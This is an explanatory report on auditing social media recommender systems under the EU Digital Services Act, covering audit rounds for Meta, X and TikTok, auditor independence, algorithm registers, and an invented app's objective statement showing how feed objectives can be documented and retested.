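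In April 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta was failing to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram. Although this finding concerned a different duty, it involved the same weak evidence. The Next Web's *Meta found in breach of EU law* reports that Meta's age checks rely mainly on the ages users declare. The Irish Examiner's *Meta breaches EU law* reports officials' estimate that about 12 per cent of under-13s in the EU use Facebook or Instagram.

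*Beyond the Checkbox* proposes testing how platforms treat minors with automated accounts. Half would claim to be 14 to 17 and half 18 to 25, with the same interests, and each would use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditor would then count how many ads matched each account's interests. This would test the live system, but the proposal is wrong to treat the lack of a significant difference between the groups as proof that the platform profiles minors. The test could have too few accounts to detect a difference, or the ads could match the video on screen instead of the viewer's profile.

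### Later rounds and who chooses the auditor

Audit opinions were more positive in the second round. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services and finds that 79 per cent of opinions on individual duties were positive, up from 72 per cent, while negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. No opinions on recommender systems were negative. KPMG itself audits platforms under the DSA, so it isn't a neutral judge of the industry's work. Even so, it reports that many platforms still explain too little about how they weight their parameters. It also found that no platform's recommender controls were mature enough for auditors to rely on them alone, so auditors had to test at least some of the results directly.

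The companies think the audits make them look worse than they are. Google points out that its services complied with 331 of 352 audited duties, or 94 per cent, yet each service got a negative overall opinion because a single failure is enough. It had already fixed 18 of the 21 failures. This is a fair complaint about the overall opinion, but a percentage can also mislead because it counts all failures equally. YouTube's failure to publish some of its terms in every EU language counts as much as a failure to assess how its feed affects people.

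Compliance percentages also leave out provisions the auditors didn't judge. After the first round, Meta reported full compliance with more than 90 per cent of 54 provisions, according to MSPoweruser's *Meta's DSA compliance reached "90%" across 54 evaluated sub-articles*. Holznagel lists 14 provisions on which EY gave no conclusion for Facebook because the Commission was investigating, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Auditors argue that the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. Holznagel replies that nothing in the DSA explicitly allows them to skip these provisions, where an audit would be most useful.

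Albert (2025) describes X's first two audits in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* The first auditor, FTI Consulting, reached conclusions on the duties under investigation and found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender, moderation and advertising contributed to systemic risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the open investigation, legal uncertainty and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. In this second audit, X received no negative opinion on any individual duty, but its overall opinion was negative because of the investigations.

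X was entitled to change auditors, and some other EU rules require companies to do so periodically to keep auditors independent. But rotation does little good if the company can choose a replacement it expects to be more lenient. An auditor paid by the company can still criticise it, however. In the third round, still incomplete on 1 December 2026, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites.

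It would be better if the regulator assigned auditors and paid them from a levy on the platforms. That would remove the incentive to please the client, but not the fear of contradicting the Commission, which Albert suspects is the real reason auditors withhold opinions. The Commission could address that fear by stating that auditors won't face penalties for a well-supported opinion that it later rejects. Until it does, the public may have to wait for the Commission's own conclusions, which can take years. It began investigating scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in April 2024, and on 3 December 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or serious the risk was, as Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission*.

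## Recording objectives and acting on audit findings

After working out what a system is set to achieve, an auditor writes it down in a form that other people can check and act on. A page is usually enough if it gives the evidence for each line.

### A finished objective statement

This statement describes the feed of Lantern, an invented photo-sharing app, as of 1 October 2026. Lantern gave the auditor its code, documentation and launch reports but withheld its ranking weights.

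| Item | Entry | Status | Evidence and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | "Keep up with your friends" | Known | Terms of service. High |
| Target variables | Whether the viewer will like, reply to or hide a post within 24 hours | Known | Documentation and training data agree. High |
| Weight of a reply | 1.7 to 3 times that of a like | Inferred | Order of 400 pairs of posts in test accounts. Medium, since the auditor had to estimate the predictions |
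| Weight of hiding a post | Negative | Sign known, size unknown | The code allows only negative values. High for the sign |
| Constraints | No more than two posts in a row by one account | Known | Code, and no exceptions in 2,000 recorded feeds. High |
| Launch metric | Daily visits | Inferred | Lantern rejected all six changes that reduced visits, including two that users preferred. Medium |
| Responsible person | Head of ranking | Known | Interviews and signed launch reports. High |
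| Changes | Reply weight raised on 12 March 2026 | Date known, reason unknown | Change log. High for the date, but the engineer responsible has left |
| Effective objective | To get people replying, whether or not they are friends | Inferred | Feeds donated by 300 users. Low, since volunteers may differ from other users |

The first and last lines don't match, but the evidence for the last line is weak, so the auditor shouldn't yet accuse Lantern of misleading anyone. Based on the statement, the auditor should next ask for the file of weights, which would settle two lines at once.

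An "unknown" entry should give the reason, because a number that a company withholds requires a different response from one that nobody recorded. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites a survey of 34 EU registers that also advises organisations to justify missing information instead of leaving the field empty.

For a credit score or a detention tool, the statement should give cut-offs instead of weights, and it should also list every recommendation the tool can make. In June 2017, such a list would have shown that ICE's tool could no longer recommend release.

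### Keeping the record up to date

An auditor's statement can go out of date the next time an engineer changes a weight, so the organisation has to keep it current. The plain-language descriptions the DSA requires are a start, though KPMG found that many of them had too little detail about weights. Even a good description would leave out the launch metric, the responsible person and the date of each change.

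Public registers go further by giving each system its own entry. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares two compulsory registers.

| | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who must register | Central government bodies whose tools affect the public | Companies offering recommendation or generative AI services to the public |
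| Who checks the entry | Nobody outside the organisation | The regulator |
| Penalty for not registering | None | Fines, or a ban on launching the service |
| Deadline for reporting a change | None | Ten working days |
| What the public sees | A searchable record of the tool's purpose, workings and impact | A few basic details, such as the name and main purpose, in Word files |

China's register had 5,822 entries by November 2025. It is closer to what an audit of objectives needs, since it covers commercial feeds and companies must answer different questions about ranking systems than about chatbots. But Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can verify so much detail, and outsiders can't check it. The register also exists partly to control systems with a "capacity for social mobilization", so a company could complete every field without doing much for its users.

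Making registration mandatory greatly increased the number of algorithmic tools on the UK's register. Departments had registered fewer than ten in 2022, when the scheme was voluntary. It became mandatory for central government in February 2024, and the total reached 59 by May 2025, according to the UK Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives a later count of 125, which includes every tool the government had identified in its main departments by March 2025. Departments still decide which changes are important enough to report.

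Voluntary registers have done worse. According to a 2024 study that Peljto and colleagues cite, more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5 per cent of entries assessed the effect on people's rights. Amsterdam's register had three entries, including one for automated parking control, when *Dutch Comfort* (2021) criticised it. The Amsterdam and Helsinki registers both left out sensitive uses like detecting welfare fraud.

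Requiring disclosure isn't enough by itself, however. Australia has required government agencies to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes many of them as hard to find or uninformative.

A complete register entry can also omit the objective. The Dutch standard has one free-text field for data, which doesn't separate training data from the data a model uses in operation. An agency could fill it in honestly without naming the outcome the model learned to predict. Still, the Dutch study found that registration made civil servants consider whether a system was justified and what risks it carried. A register with a field for the target variable might similarly have prompted the health-care team lead to find out what the "risk engine" predicted.

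*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) divides any machine-learning task into data, a model and something to optimise. Developers already have standard documents for the first two, datasheets and model cards, and a reward report covers the third. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers update the report throughout a system's life, recording what the system optimises, which alternatives they considered and what evidence would prove their assumptions wrong.

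That last item would be worth adding to an objective statement. Lantern's engineers might write, "We expect a higher reply weight to bring friends together, and we will reverse it if hostile replies rise by a tenth." Anyone could then check whether the engineers reversed the change after such a rise.

Gilbert and colleagues filled in reports for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic controller. The range of examples suggests the template is flexible. But none of the researchers worked for Meta, so the BlenderBot report is poor evidence that a company would write candidly about its own launch metric.

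A fourth proposal would require companies to report adverse outcomes to a regulator, as drug makers must report suspected side effects. Under such a rule, Facebook might have had to report its findings about the angry emoji two years before the public learned of them.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but it is too new to show how fully they will comply. A feed's harms can also be spread over millions of people, with no single incident to report. And if companies only have to report the harms they know about, some will stop looking for them. A reporting duty for feeds would therefore need to specify which tests a company must run and how large a change it must report.

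Regulators should probably hold the full statement, including exact weights, while the public sees the target variables, the launch metric and the dates of major changes. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) proposes a database of audit results so that companies can't use confidentiality agreements to hide bad ones.

### EU action against X and TikTok

The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, nearly two years after opening its case, as Bellissens (2026) reports in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. This was the Commission's first non-compliance decision under the DSA, according to Pingen (2026) in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. A summary by SCL, also called *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025), lists three breaches:

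- X misled users by selling the blue tick as a sign of verification without properly checking who the buyers were.
- Its advertising database wasn't transparent enough.
- It failed to give researchers access to public data.

None of these concerns how X ranks posts, although the third makes it harder for outsiders to study the ranking.

The Commission has come closer to addressing ranking in its cases against TikTok, in which it issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. The first, on 6 February, concerned addictive design. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) criticises infinite scroll, autoplay and the recommender, and reports that TikTok disregarded warning signs such as how long minors use the app at night. TikTok called these findings "categorically false", according to Gizmodo's *EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely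 Violates the Law*.

The second set, on 24 July, concerned minors' accounts. According to the Maltese regulator IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission wants TikTok to show minors' posts only to followers they have accepted, unless older minors choose otherwise, and to stop recommending those posts in the For You feed.

The third, on 6 November, challenges part of the feed's objective. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok leads people into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects like sadness or body image, and that it did not properly assess or reduce this risk. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, Martin (2026) reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. Officials argued that such videos do harm through repetition.

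The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users say they want, stop relying on viewing time and make its controls easier to reach, according to Chan (2026) in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. Suppose a feed gives each video 0.05 points per predicted second of viewing, plus the predicted chance that the user would ask for more like it. If a user lingers on weight-loss videos but has asked for cooking, removing the viewing-time points could move cooking videos above weight-loss videos.

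| Video | Predicted viewing | Chance of asking for more | Score with viewing time | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | 40 seconds | 0.10 | 2.10 | 0.10 |
| Cooking | 20 seconds | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.60 |

The weight-loss video ranks first until the feed stops using viewing time. The remedy would work less well in practice, because few people state their preferences often, and someone with an eating disorder might ask for weight-loss videos. It's also unclear whether a like would count as an explicit preference. TikTok could remove viewing time from its formula but still choose between versions of the feed by how long people watch, so an effective order would have to cover the metric used for that choice too.

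TikTok rejects the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The Commission, however, found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) points out a weakness in TikTok's evidence. TikTok uses "dispersion models" to break up runs of similar videos, but doesn't specify in its 2025 risk report how much repetition it allows. It supports the report's rating of the remaining risk with figures on videos it removed for breaking its rules. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so those figures can't show whether users still get five videos in a row on the same subject.

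TikTok may have had better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that the company kept about 10 per cent of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. Comparing that group with everyone else could show whether the changes worked.

The Commission's findings are preliminary, and it hasn't ordered TikTok to change anything based on them. TikTok can examine the evidence and respond before a final decision, which could bring a fine. Outsiders can't yet judge who is right, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms gaming them. Officials disclosed that they had used internal documents and analysed around 20,000 videos, and that they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. It is plausible that they could show rabbit holes exist without it, but the Commission would need TikTok's settings and launch records to confirm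 that the company had stopped using viewing time.

The case has already influenced a proposed law, the KIDS Act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026. The Act would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. Because of the word "solely", a feed that gave explicit preferences even a tiny weight might comply.

### Do audits change systems?

Most auditors can't fine anyone, and many audits have no visible effect. In a 2024 paper, Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultants and governments. They concluded that audits don't consistently lead to concrete consequences, such as a redesign or a ban. Academic audits often had no clear impact, while journalists' investigations had the most impact. One investigation helped to end the use of an algorithm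 that favoured rich, urban patients when allocating liver transplants.

The comparison is a little unfair to academics. Birhane and colleagues gathered every academic audit they could find in their chosen venues, but for journalism they looked at ProPublica and The Markup, two of the field's most prominent outlets. They also note that academic work can take years to have an effect.

Audits are more likely to bring change when they name a target and make a specific demand. In the 2018 Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru compared the error rates of face-analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ across demographic groups. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) credits the results with putting pressure on the companies to act. By contrast, HireVue commissioned an audit of its own hiring software and set the scope, and critics found the audit too general to support any particular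 demand. HireVue announced an end to its analysis of applicants' faces only after a privacy group had complained to a federal regulator.

Legal power also helps. The American Civil Liberties Union won a court order that stopped Idaho from using an algorithm to cut support for people with developmental disabilities. In the UK, the legal non-profit Foxglove helped get the government to abandon algorithms for grading school-leavers and sorting visa applicants. Companies sometimes act without a court order, as Twitter did when it stopped automatically cropping most image previews. A court order can also fail, as the settlement with ICE's New York office showed.

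A repeat test shows whether a promised change happened. *Saving Face* (2020) retested face-analysis companies and found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task earlier audits publicised. Large gaps remained in other tasks. A second test should therefore include something the first one didn't. If TikTok starts breaking up runs of weight-loss videos, for example, the auditor should also check for runs of gambling videos.

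Feeds are harder to retest than face-analysis software because the posts change along with the ranking. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to reproduce earlier audits a few years later and found that some of the original videos were about events that had since passed. If the first auditor hasn't saved the recommended videos, nobody can tell whether a different result comes from new videos or a new algorithm. Auditors should save everything they see and retest soon after the platform changes its algorithm.

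It is hard to know how much each of these features contributes. Birhane and colleagues didn't compare otherwise similar audits with and without them, and auditors may choose to name targets that were already close to changing. But the features take little work to include. Lantern's auditor could ask the company to reduce the weight of a reply to match that of a like by 1 February, then run new pairs of posts through the test accounts in the second week of February. If posts with many predicted replies still rank above posts with slightly more predicted likes, the auditor can take both sets of results to the regulator.
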